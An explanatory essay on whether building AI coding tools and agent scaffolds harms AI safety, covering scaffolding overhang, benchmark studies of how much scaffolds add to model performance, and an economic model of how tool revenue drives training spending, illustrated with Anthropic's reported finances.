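# Whether building or publishing AI coding tools and agent frameworks is bad for safety

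## The question and the tools it concerns

AI coding tools are programs that use a language model to work on software. They show the model a programmer's files, make the changes it proposes and run the result. Agent frameworks help developers build similar programs for any kind of task. Neither changes the underlying model, but both let it do more. People who worry about the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether anyone should build these tools. Some think the tools make it more profitable to train stronger models, and so leave less time to make those models safe. Others think the tools reveal what existing models can do while there is still time to react.

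In late 2024, software developer Yonatan Cale asked on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the argument about AI risk, whether it was good or bad to build tools like Cursor, Codebuff or Replit. Cursor is a code editor with a model built in, Codebuff is an agent that programmers run from the command line, and Replit is a website where people write and host programs, increasingly by describing what they want. Cale didn't want to help destroy the world, but he thought building a competitor would be fun and saw easy ways to improve on the existing tools.

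One consideration Cale had heard in favour of building these tools concerns the safety policies of AI companies. Several companies have published *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous capability at which they say they will add safeguards or stop. A threshold works only if somebody notices that a model has reached it. A model may already have a dangerous capability that no one can use until better software exists around it. This is called a *scaffolding overhang*, and whoever builds the software exposes it. Cale added that exposing it is only as useful as the policy behind the threshold. He also thought that his own tool would contain little beyond programming knowledge. It would keep track of which functions the model had already looked at and explain how to write good tests, and he did not expect that to make a model better at learning in general or at acting on its own for long periods.

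He argued against building on the grounds that people can always find a reason to advance capabilities and that a coding tool is hardly a safety project, so the bar should be high. He was also puzzled that a cofounder of the prediction-market site Manifold had created Codebuff, and that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was encouraging developers to build agents, because he would have expected both to be wary of advancing capabilities. He was right about Anthropic's encouragement. In a post about SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, Anthropic described its own set-up in detail and predicted that outside developers would soon find ways to beat its score.

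The replies were short. One commenter called such tools net negative because they make training better language models more profitable, and Cale thanked the commenter but did not rebut the point. Another was not very confident but avoided this kind of work because better scaffolding might close most of the gap between current models and superintelligent autonomous agents. The commenter imagined a model about as capable as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of that autumn, that had been trained to use perfect software around it. The software would let the model look up anything on a computer, use any function that a person could use, and keep its own notes. The commenter could not rule out that such a system would begin to improve itself, though slowly and perhaps at prohibitive cost.

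Cale answered that a simple tool for running commands with administrator rights would supply most of that list already. What it would not supply was skill at machine-learning research, and his product would hardly affect that either. (He also wondered about forbidding customers to use it for machine-learning work.)

Cale and this commenter share the premise that if a lot of capability is waiting for better software, building that software both reveals the capability and releases it. *The Agency Overhang*, an essay on this worry, describes the bad case, in which new scaffolds or training techniques quickly turn relatively harmless AI systems into extremely dangerous ones. Whether to close the overhang now depends on how dangerous today's models would be once it is closed, and the two of them guessed differently about that. Cale's rebuttal also weakens his own best argument for building a coding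 tool, along with the best argument against it, because if a bare command line already supplies nearly everything, the tool has little overhang left to expose. He seems to have partly recognized this, since he added that many people were working on the problem and that it evidently took more than connecting a model to a command line.

### What a scaffold adds to a model

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. It can write a request to do so, and a *scaffold* is the software around the model that acts on such requests. The scaffold consists of the prompts, the tools, some form of memory and the loop that connects them. Many developers call it a harness, and *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) treats the two words as near-synonyms and describes an agent as a model plus everything around it. A *coding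 agent* is a model in a scaffold that reads, writes and runs code over many steps, such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or the current version of Cursor.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows one request through the command-line version of Codex. A user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a project to newcomers. The scaffold puts other text before the user's message: general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, the folders it may write to, when it must ask permission, and the name of the folder it is working in. The model first responds with a request to run a command that prints the README. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the end of the text, and sends everything back to the model. Now that the model has the file's contents, it might request an edit, and then a command to check the edit. The scaffold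 carries out each request and reports the result. The loop stops when the model makes no further request and only reports that the diagram is in place. In Bolin's example, the user then complains that the diagram lacks the bike shed, and the loop starts again with the complaint added to the text.

Codex sends the whole history to the model on every pass, so the text grows towards the limit of what the model can handle in one call. Before it reaches that limit, the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter version. Much of what scaffolds do is bookkeeping of this kind.

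Longer jobs work the same way. In one run that Anthropic published, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked over a repository, wrote and ran a script to reproduce a bug, changed the source code, ran the script again and submitted its fix after 12 steps. Some other runs took more than 100 turns. The scaffold had only a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files, because Anthropic wanted to give the model as much control as possible.

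Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven scaffolds. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of Python and a single tool, while Claude Code offers its model 43 tools. Mini-SWE-agent's developers report benchmark scores in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times its size, but the comparison is rough because the models and dates differ. It lends some support to Cale's remark about the command line, at least for fixing bugs that somebody has already described. Most of the remaining code in the large products is for safety controls, error recovery, cost management and user extensions.

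AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, calls scaffolding a fuzzy term but notes that it usually excludes anything that alters the model's internals. By that definition, building a scaffold doesn't involve training a model. AI companies both build scaffolds and train models. One of their training methods is *end-to-end reinforcement learning*, which trains a model on the outcome of whole tasks rather than on individual steps that humans understand. Outsiders can rarely tell how much of an agent's improvement from one year to the next came from training and how much came from the scaffold.

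Scaffolds also matter to people who test models. *Elicitation* means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can, and a good scaffold is one of the main ways to do it. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model could do with the best methods and what a test measured. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) traces the idea to three organisations that evaluate models: Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Apollo's version was that models that fail a task without tools often succeed when the tester sets them up better. According to AISafety.info, this matters for safety because users will build scaffolds for a model once it is released, so a test without scaffolds measures something weaker than what the public will soon have.

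Tests can also overstate what a system can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, uses the similar-sounding phrase "evaluation gap" for systems that do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions. Daily use of a coding tool provides evidence about this gap too, because it shows how well a model handles messy work that no tester designed.

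### Kinds of tool, and what people do with them

Cale's examples are all coding tools, but they differ in how much they leave to the user. *AI-assisted code tools of the now*, a blogger's list of such products, sorts them by how much code the user deals with, placing Replit in the middle and Cursor and Claude Code at the end where users deal with all of it. The products also change quickly. When Cale wrote, Cursor was mostly a copy of the popular editor VS Code with some well-designed commands for calling a model. By early 2026 its makers were using it to run large groups of agents. The programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog that they had set the agents to build a web browser from scratch, and that the agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Readers were sceptical at first, because the project's automatic checks were failing and it came without build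 instructions. Even so, "a tool like Cursor" meant something much more autonomous in 2026 than in Cale's question, which strengthens the arguments both for and against building such tools.

General agent frameworks, such as LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI, are libraries that a developer imports to build an agent for any purpose. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) excludes them from its comparison of thirteen open-source coding agents because they are not specific to software engineering. For the same reason, their makers cannot use Cale's defence that a programming tool is too specialised to help with autonomy in general. But the frameworks may have little influence on the leading coding agents. The makers of all eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined wrote their own loops instead of using such a framework. The direct effect of a framework is probably on everyone else who builds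 agents, a large and varied group.

The two kinds have since become less distinct. LangChain's makers have released their own agent, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* announced a library that gives outside developers the building blocks of Claude Code.

Evaluation frameworks, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, run a model or an agent through a set of tasks and score the results. Their users are mostly testers, and nobody buys the output, so the argument from profit barely applies to them. But testing an agent also requires a scaffold, and a scaffold written for a test can do paid work too if its user runs it on a real project. Anthropic used code from SWE-agent, an academic project, to build the agent for its SWE-bench post.

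A builder also has to decide what to do with the finished tool. Someone who writes a scaffold for private use changes one person's output and pays the model's maker some fees. But a tool used privately inside an AI company can speed up the development of the next model while outsiders learn nothing from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such internal systems among the things the public knows least about. Selling a tool brings in customers and revenue, and the one-line reply to Cale was about selling. Publishing the code lets anyone copy it, improve it and connect it to a different model. OpenAI has published the code for the command-line version of Codex, and Bolin notes that users can connect it to any service that follows the same interface.

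The remaining option is to share only what was learned from the tool, for example by publishing a score or privately warning a company that its model did something alarming. This would seem to provide most of the knowledge while accelerating AI development the least, although competitors who hear of a success also learn what is worth building.

In practice these acts overlap, because a company that sells a tool publishes much of its design whether it wants to or not. Rombaut had to leave Claude Code out of his study because Anthropic had not published its source code. A few months later, Barbaste and colleagues could include it because a copy of the source was circulating. They also compared versions of the same products three months apart. In that time Codex had adopted, word for word, Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks (the points at which users attach their own commands) and had added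 a feature for importing Claude Code's sessions and settings.

### What "net negative for safety" means

A tool is net negative for safety if it does more to raise the danger from advanced AI than to lower it. The question doesn't cover most of what a reviewer would care about, such as whether the tool saves users time or writes insecure code.

Coding tools can raise the danger by leaving less time to prepare. *Acceleration* is how much sooner an action brings about a given level of AI capability. If better tools cause a system able to run a research laboratory to arrive in May instead of June, safety researchers and governments lose a month. They may regain some of it. *Clawback* is the part of an acceleration that is later lost because developers have already made the easy improvements and the next ones are harder.

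A tool can also increase the danger at a given time without making any new model arrive sooner. A better scaffold lets a model already on sale do more for everyone who uses it, including people who want to break into computers.

Better knowledge of what models can do counts against both of these, but it lowers the danger only if somebody acts on it, as in Cale's proviso about the quality of the safety policies. A company benefits from the tool if it learns early that its model has passed a threshold and then adds safeguards. If the company would have carried on regardless, the tool has sped things up and the warning has made no difference.

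All of these are *counterfactual effects*, meaning differences from what would have happened without the action. Builders of coding tools often have many competitors, and much of what one of them adds, another would have added some weeks later. People sometimes offer this as an excuse, and it is a fair one for acceleration, but it applies to the knowledge too. A builder who doesn't change the pace of progress, because someone else was about to release the same thing, has probably revealed nothing that people wouldn't have learned from the other product.

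Researchers compare scaffolds with larger models using the *compute-equivalent gain*. A scaffold with a gain of five raises a model's score as much as training it with five times the compute would have. The gain is specific to a particular model and set of tasks, so a large gain at fixing bugs is weak evidence of how far the same scaffold would take a model towards the self-improving agent that worried Cale's commenter.

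## How much a scaffold adds to a model

The arguments for and against building coding tools both assume that a better scaffold makes a model noticeably more capable. If it doesn't, a new tool won't speed up AI progress much or reveal much about the models people run in it. Researchers have measured the effect since 2023, with very different results. Some could hardly distinguish the effect of changing the scaffold from the variation between repeated runs of the same test, while others found scaffolds that did the same work as more expensive ones for a hundredth of the price.

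### Converting a score into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of a compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed techniques that improve a model after its main training run, such as giving it tools, prompting it differently, putting it in a scaffold, choosing among several of its answers, or fine-tuning it (training it a little more on selected data). Papers on these techniques report gains on different benchmarks, and ten points on a maths test may be worth more or less than ten points on a general-knowledge test. Training compute offers a common unit because models reliably improve with more of it.

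The gain from a technique is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model that is then tested with the technique, and C′ is an estimate of the training compute a model without the technique would need to reach the same score.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It scored higher than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train. Since 20C of ordinary training wasn't enough to match Toolformer, C′ must be larger than 20C, so the gain is more than 20. On question answering, Toolformer beat OPT, a model trained with about 7 times as much compute, so we know only that the gain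 there is more than 7.

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. They were also cheap to develop, and any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Few organisations could afford the roughly $50 million of compute used to train GPT-4, but many more could afford to improve such a model afterwards. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested that developers leave a safety buffer by adding protections before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, to allow for improvements that other people will make.

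The survey provides less evidence about scaffolds than these figures suggest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Toolformer needed fine-tuning, so part of its gain didn't come from what most people mean by scaffolding. Only one of the survey's three scaffolding techniques, an agent called LATS, had enough data for an estimate. Its estimated gain was above 10 on a set of short programming problems, and it cost about 80 times as much to run as the simple prompting it outperformed.

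### Savings of up to a hundredfold

*Just a Wrapper?*, a post by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at MIT, returns to the question for the much more complex scaffolds that developers have built since. Its data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records agents' accuracy and cost, and cover 18 models on benchmarks in software engineering, web browsing and science. Most of the comparisons are between one general-purpose scaffold, in which the model does everything by writing Python, and a scaffold written for the specific benchmark.

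In the strongest cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues compare this saving to about two years of progress on models, because better algorithms typically cut the price of a given level of AI performance tenfold in a year. Most specialised scaffolds also raised accuracy, though some used far more text to do so. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others, and any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same relative ranking.

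They also asked whether the model or the scaffold accounts for more of the differences in accuracy. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the price alone, which explained about half the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold then improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model did.

Gundlach and colleagues caution that nearly all their gains are relative to one baseline scaffold, and that the gains would have been much larger against a baseline without tools. They add that the specialised scaffolds may be of little help outside their own benchmarks, and that the data can't show whether scaffolds have improved over time or how much further they could improve.

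*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) found the opposite ranking on medical tasks. It tested five open models in five general-purpose scaffolds on 107 tasks, three times each. The model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores and the scaffold for 12%. Another 12% came from particular scaffolds suiting particular models, and the remaining 18% was variation between identical runs. These shares depend on which models and scaffolds a study includes. *MedicalHarness* included no specialised scaffolds and did not adjust for price, so its result doesn't contradict the one from MIT. It is probably the better guide for someone building a general tool.

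### Comparing good coding tools with each other

Cale was thinking of adding another coding tool to a market that already had several good ones. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested almost exactly that situation. It ran seven models in Claude Code, in the open-source OpenCode, and in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The tasks were mostly real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. Earlier comparisons had usually run each combination once, although ten identical runs on this benchmark can differ by as much as 6 points. Liu and Han therefore repeated many of their runs unchanged, so they could compare the differences between tools with the variation between identical runs.

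On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same model in the same scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed a median of 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. Liu and Han also ran four of the models on the remaining 447 tasks, which gave twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on the same model. In eight of these, the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average. This supports Cale's remark about the command line, at least for fixing bugs. On the hard tasks, Claude Opus 5 did about as well in a year-old release of Claude Code as in the current one.

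There were exceptions. One of the Qwen models had a solve rate 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response reached the maximum length and OpenCode did not. A DeepSeek model, however, did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, and less than 2 points better on the larger set.

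With 45 tasks, the experiment would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, so it could have missed some moderate effects. The larger set gives more precise results, but Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of it in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could not have raised the score much.

Averages across models can also hide large effects. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Code with Codex on 98 laboratory science tasks, using four models that ran in both. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14 points higher in Claude Code and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15 points higher in Codex, but the average difference over all four models was almost exactly zero.

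Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a similar pattern in accuracy and a much larger one in cost. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. The pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the 8-point gap was close to being distinguishable from chance. But for each task solved, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as a scaffold called Goose. (A token is a short piece of text, the unit in which companies charge for their models.)

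The factor of 40 may be too high. Goose's total for one of the models works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn. According to Liu and Han, even mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, not counting the history, so Goose's counter probably leaves out text that the other counters include. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap, although they consider the ratio sound. Liu and Han calculated costs from a single price list for each model and found smaller differences. On some models the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, and on another it cost 3 to 4 times as much.

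### Where differences above 20 points come from

Several other studies report much larger effects on accuracy. Liu and Han cite a spread of 23.8 points across six scaffolds in *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on realistic office and computer work. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic scaffold, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in an agent called Latch. Replacing Opus with the smaller Claude Sonnet in Claude Code lowered the score by only 3 points. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) also finds large spreads for single models on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, another set of command-line tasks. The people who submit results to the leaderboard choose their own models and settings, so those spreads don't come from a controlled experiment.

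*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how such gaps arise. It tested general-purpose scaffolds on 350 bug reports. These scaffolds weren't written for the benchmark, so each needs an adapter, software that passes the task in and the solution out. With a minimal adapter, the scaffold OpenClaw solved 19.3% of the tasks. With a complete adapter and the same model, it solved 71.2%. The minimal adapter required the model to write its changes in a strict format, and 69% of its submissions had formatting errors that kept them from being applied to the code. The complete adapter let the model edit the files directly and then extracted the changes itself. Comparing a scaffold that has a complete adapter with one that has a minimal adapter would therefore mostly measure the difference between the adapters.

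Zheng and colleagues then gave seven scaffolds complete adapters and ran each one three times with each of three models. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was still 24.3 points with one model and about 10 with the other two. Most of the gap came from GenericAgent, which is designed to use as little text as possible, and a modified version of it. GenericAgent was last with every model, and the modified version was always second to last. Without those two, the gaps shrink to about 4, 6 and 10 points, much closer to what Liu and Han found.

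Wang and colleagues found that scores often differed because an agent had not delivered an answer. On two of their four kinds of task, they compared scores on only those questions that a model had answered in every scaffold. In eight of ten cases, the scaffolds' scores then differed by only 2 to 6 points, while the share of questions answered differed by as much as 54 points. A scaffold that runs out of time or loses the answer is worse to use, but its low score is weak evidence of what the model knows.

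Unequal access to information also produces gaps. Liu and Han discarded early runs in which their agents had web access, because 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix. Zheng and colleagues found the official fixes in the project histories that came with many of their tasks, and removing them lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8 points. In tests without such precautions, a scaffold with a good search tool could score well by finding the official fixes.

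*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared a simple loop with two scaffolds that had separate planning stages. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scores were 14 points apart when attempts that ended in technical errors counted as failures, and 28 points apart when the ones affected by a known software defect were left out. The simple loop also had different tools, including a web browser where the other two had web search and a text editor, so part of the gap may be due to the tools rather than the planning.

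Some features of a scaffold do improve a model's performance, so these explanations don't cover everything. Wang and colleagues also built a scaffold whose features they could switch off one at a time, and limited how much text the model could receive in one call. On browser tasks, switching off the summaries of older history lowered one model's score from 44% to 5% and another's from 18% to 1%, mostly because the history outgrew the limit.

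The studies suggest that a tool's effect on accuracy depends mainly on what its users would otherwise use. Someone who has only a badly connected scaffold, or one that handles long tasks poorly, can gain 20 points or more from a good one. Someone who already uses Claude Code or Codex will usually gain or lose a few points with another general tool, depending on the model. The effect of a specialised scaffold for a field that general ones handle badly falls somewhere in between. Cale's planned competitor to Cursor was closest to the second case, which weakens the claims that it would have accelerated AI and that it would have revealed something new.

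The average effect matters most for the productivity of a large group of users who run many different models. The best pairing of scaffold and model matters more for revealing hidden capability, because one scaffold that suits a model unusually well is enough to show what the model can do. Gundlach and colleagues recommend that testers who want to know a model's maximum capability run it in several scaffolds and take the best result.

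### Whether stronger models need scaffolds less

If scaffolds mainly compensate for models' weaknesses, they should matter less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this with ten models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, running each in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On bug reports, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Across the DeepSeek models, the advantage first grew and then shrank, and the strongest model did almost equally well in both scaffolds.

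The pattern reversed on less familiar work. In ProgramBench, an agent has to write a whole program from scratch that behaves like an existing one. The weaker models gained little from the more elaborate scaffold, and only the newest models made consistent use of it. On the full benchmark, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent and 52.3 in Claude Code, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved from 45.1 to 52.8. Hu and colleagues suggest that bug reports have become so popular as a test that companies may have trained their models on similar tasks. The models would then have learned to do some of the scaffold's work themselves.

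They also added individual features to mini-SWE-agent. Proper tools for reading and editing files raised the score by about 4 points, and helpers with a narrow assignment, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised it by 4 to 6. Two other common features lowered the score: general-purpose helpers and summarising the history to save space. Summarising lowered it by 4 to 5 points, presumably because the summaries left out requirements that the model needed later. In one task, the model in mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times, gathered little information about its main functions, and passed 25% of the tests. With all the features added, it ran the program 43 times and passed 68%.

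Starace had also preregistered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but it was wrong. Among the three Anthropic models, the most capable gained the most from the planning scaffolds on the harder questions. GPT-5.5, however, varied by only 4 to 6 points.

Gundlach and colleagues considered the possibility that future models will write whatever tools they need, but their personal view is that scaffolds will remain important or become more so. On the present evidence, a scaffolding overhang is most likely to exist in the newest models, on long tasks that nobody has trained them for. This partly supports the commenter who worried about what better software would do for a model like o1. But Hu and colleagues measured gains of under 10 points on such tasks, far short of the leap to a self-improving agent that the commenter had in mind.

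### Why cost matters when accuracy stays the same

Zheng and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show how far accuracy and cost can come apart:

| Scaffold | Tasks solved | Cost of all 350 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 81.7% | $36 |
| OpenClaw | 79.8% | $50 |
| nanobot | 79.6% | $78 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 76.5% | $41 |
| ZeroClaw | 76.1% | $99 |
| Meta-Harness | 74.9% | $13 |
| GenericAgent | 71.5% | $12 |

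The most expensive scaffold cost eight times as much as the cheapest and scored only 5 points higher. (Meta-Harness is the modified GenericAgent, which a model rewrote using feedback from these same tasks, so its score is inflated.) Spending more doesn't reliably improve results either. Vats and Golev cite two results for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which the less accurate scaffold used 65 times as many tokens.

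The choice of model can affect cost even more. Hermes Agent with an older model, GLM 5.1, cost $389 and solved only 73.1% of the tasks.

A scaffold that lowers the cost of each attempt can raise accuracy, because the same budget covers more attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, and a test shows which attempts worked, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.3, cutting the cost per attempt to a quarter allows four attempts for the price of one and raises the chance of success from 30% to 76%.

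A model tends to fail the same tasks again, so real attempts aren't independent. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, a repeat run changed only about 6 of the 45 outcomes. If half of those changes were improvements, a second attempt would have added about 3 solved tasks, or 7 percentage points. That is far less than the formula predicts, but still more than most of the differences they found between scaffolds.

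Several techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey also improve accuracy but cost more to run. One generates 100 solutions to a maths problem and has a separate model choose the best. It had a compute-equivalent gain above 26 but cost 200 times as much to run. At that price it's useful for little beyond demonstrations, but cheaper scaffolds would make it practical for ordinary work.

Cost also determines which jobs people give to an agent. The difference between 3 cents and 28 cents for a single bug fix hardly matters to someone who would otherwise pay a programmer, but it matters a great deal for a project as large as Cursor's browser experiment, or for an attacker who wants to probe thousands of computers. Agents also take up the user's time. Vats and Golev found that agents in OpenCode spent about two turns per task without editing a file or running a new command. The user has to wait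 through those turns and check that they did no harm.

A scaffold can therefore make a model more useful without raising its score on any benchmark. The effect on the model maker's revenue is less clear, because a scaffold that uses fewer tokens also reduces what the user pays for each task. If it halves the tokens per task and token prices stay the same, revenue rises only if people run more than twice as many tasks.

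## How revenue from tools leads to better models

The only reason the commenter gave Cale for calling coding tools net negative was that they make it more profitable to train better language models. That reason assumes several steps. A tool makes a model more useful, so customers buy more tokens. The company behind the model then expects a stronger model to earn more, so the company and its investors spend more on training one. The stronger model arrives sooner than it otherwise would have.

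Any of these steps can fail. A customer on a fixed monthly subscription can use more tokens without paying more. A customer who switches tools may keep using the same model, so the model's developer gains nothing from the switch. A developer that can't get more chips can't train a larger model, however much it expects to earn.

A company can use revenue from its tools to pay for the chips and salaries that training requires. Expected revenue also gives it a reason to raise capital and order chips years in advance. A company with large reserves doesn't need current sales to pay for its next model, but its investors still need to believe that somebody will buy what the model produces.

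### How much a better tool should raise spending

Suppose a company spends T on training a model and then earns s·A·T^a from it, where A is the size of the market and s is the share of the model's potential value that tools turn into revenue. The exponent a, which is between 0 and 1, describes how much revenue grows when the company trains a stronger model. If a is 0.5, the company must spend four times as much on training to double its revenue, and if a is 0.2, it must spend 32 times as much.

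The company wants the largest possible profit, s·A·T^a − T. It should keep adding to T until the last dollar of training brings in exactly one dollar, which happens when a·s·A·T^(a−1) = 1. Solving for T gives the best budget:

T = (a·s·A)^(1/(1−a))

If better tools raise s by 10%, the best budget grows by a factor of 1.1^(1/(1−a)), which is an increase of 21% if a is 0.5 and about 13% if a is 0.2. Each dollar of training earns 10% more, so the company expands its budget until diminishing returns cancel that gain. If returns diminish slowly, it has to spend a lot more before it reaches that point.

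For small changes, when better tools bring the company one extra dollar of revenue from its existing model, its best training budget rises by a/(1−a) dollars. That is one dollar if a is 0.5 and 25 cents if a is 0.2.

These values of a are illustrations, and the calculation leaves out competitors, uncertainty and chip shortages. It also assumes that a tool is worth more when the AI model in it is stronger, which is why s multiplies T^a. If a tool instead added a fixed amount of revenue whatever the AI model, the best training budget wouldn't change. If it helped weak models most, customers would have less reason to pay for a strong one, and the best budget would fall.

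Some tools seem to help stronger models more than weaker ones, and others seem to help them less. The elaborate scaffold that Hu and colleagues tested generally helped stronger models less on bug reports but more on whole programs. A tool for routine fixes may therefore do little to increase demand for better models, while a tool for long and unfamiliar projects probably increases it. A stronger model would probably have less need for Cale's planned features, such as advice on writing good tests.

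### What economists have found about similar cases

*General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) describes the same mechanism for technologies such as the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors, which many industries build into their own products. When those industries improve their products, they enlarge the market for the underlying technology and raise the return on improving it. Better semiconductors, in turn, make it worthwhile to invent new products that use them.

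Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also concluded that markets tend to produce too little of this innovation, and too late. A company that improves a product pays the full cost, but part of the benefit goes to the semiconductor maker and to everyone else who uses the better chips that follow. Someone who wants AI progress to be slower has reason to welcome that shortfall. The shortfall is smaller when one company makes both the model and the tool. Anthropic, for example, has more reason to invest in improving Claude Code than an outside builder has to invest in its own tool, because Anthropic also collects the money from the extra tokens.

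*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) tested whether larger expected sales lead to more research. It used the ageing of the American population, which predictably enlarged the market for some kinds of drugs and shrank it for others. Companies introduced more new drugs where the market was growing, and the effect was large. Demographic change doesn't depend on what drug companies invent, so the study could separate the effect of sales on research from the effect of research on sales. The two are hard to separate in AI because companies have released better tools and better models at the same time.

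Drug research also differs from model training in that a drug company that expects more patients can usually hire more chemists, whereas the chips an AI company wants may already be sold.

### What Anthropic earned and spent

The most detailed evidence comes from the accounts in Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus it had to publish to sell shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025, and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026.

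Anthropic's largest expense is compute, the chips and data centres it uses to train models and run them for customers. The table below combines the revenue figures with compute costs. The costs for 2025 come from The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), those for the two half-years from The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and those for the third quarter of 2026 from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

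| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | 201% | $2.14 billion |
| All of 2025 | $4.59 billion | $7.33 billion | 160% | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | 55% | $0.69 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion | about 59% | $0.57 billion |

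(Headlines gave a much larger loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Nearly all of it was an accounting charge that arose because Anthropic's own valuation had gone up.)

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve paying customers and at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude. Free public access accounted for the rest of its compute spending. After paying to serve its customers, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, compared with 12 cents a year earlier. Fees to partners and marketing costs reduced that to 66 cents.

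The money left over from sales therefore mattered little when Cale asked his question. Even in early 2025, Anthropic had only about $140 million left after serving its customers, while its compute for training, research and internal use cost at least $1.2 billion, and investors paid the difference. By 2026, customers were paying enough to cover that compute as well.

Expected revenue influenced Anthropic's chip purchases all along. Anthropic says that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it must have ordered much of what it used in early 2026 between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Its revenue had not yet passed $1.2 billion in any half-year, so it was buying chips for customers it did not yet have.

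We can also roughly estimate the exponent a from the accounts. In the formula, the best training budget is a fraction a of revenue. Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use came to 36% of revenue in the first half of 2026. But a company has to train a model before it can sell access to it, and the same kind of spending in the first half of 2025 was only 7% of revenue one year later. With a between 0.07 and 0.36, a 10% rise in s would raise the training budget by 11% to 16%, and an extra dollar of revenue would raise it by 8 to 57 cents. These figures are only accurate to an order of magnitude, because they leave out researchers' salaries and assume that Anthropic chose the best budget in a market that grew 14-fold in a year.

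### How much of the revenue comes from coding

The profit argument is about tools, but Anthropic's total revenue covers everything that people do with Claude. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that in 2025 about $3.8 billion came from customers who paid by usage and $789 million came from subscriptions. This supports the claim that more tokens lead to more revenue, because most of this revenue came from customers who pay more when they use more. The figures don't show how much of the usage was coding.

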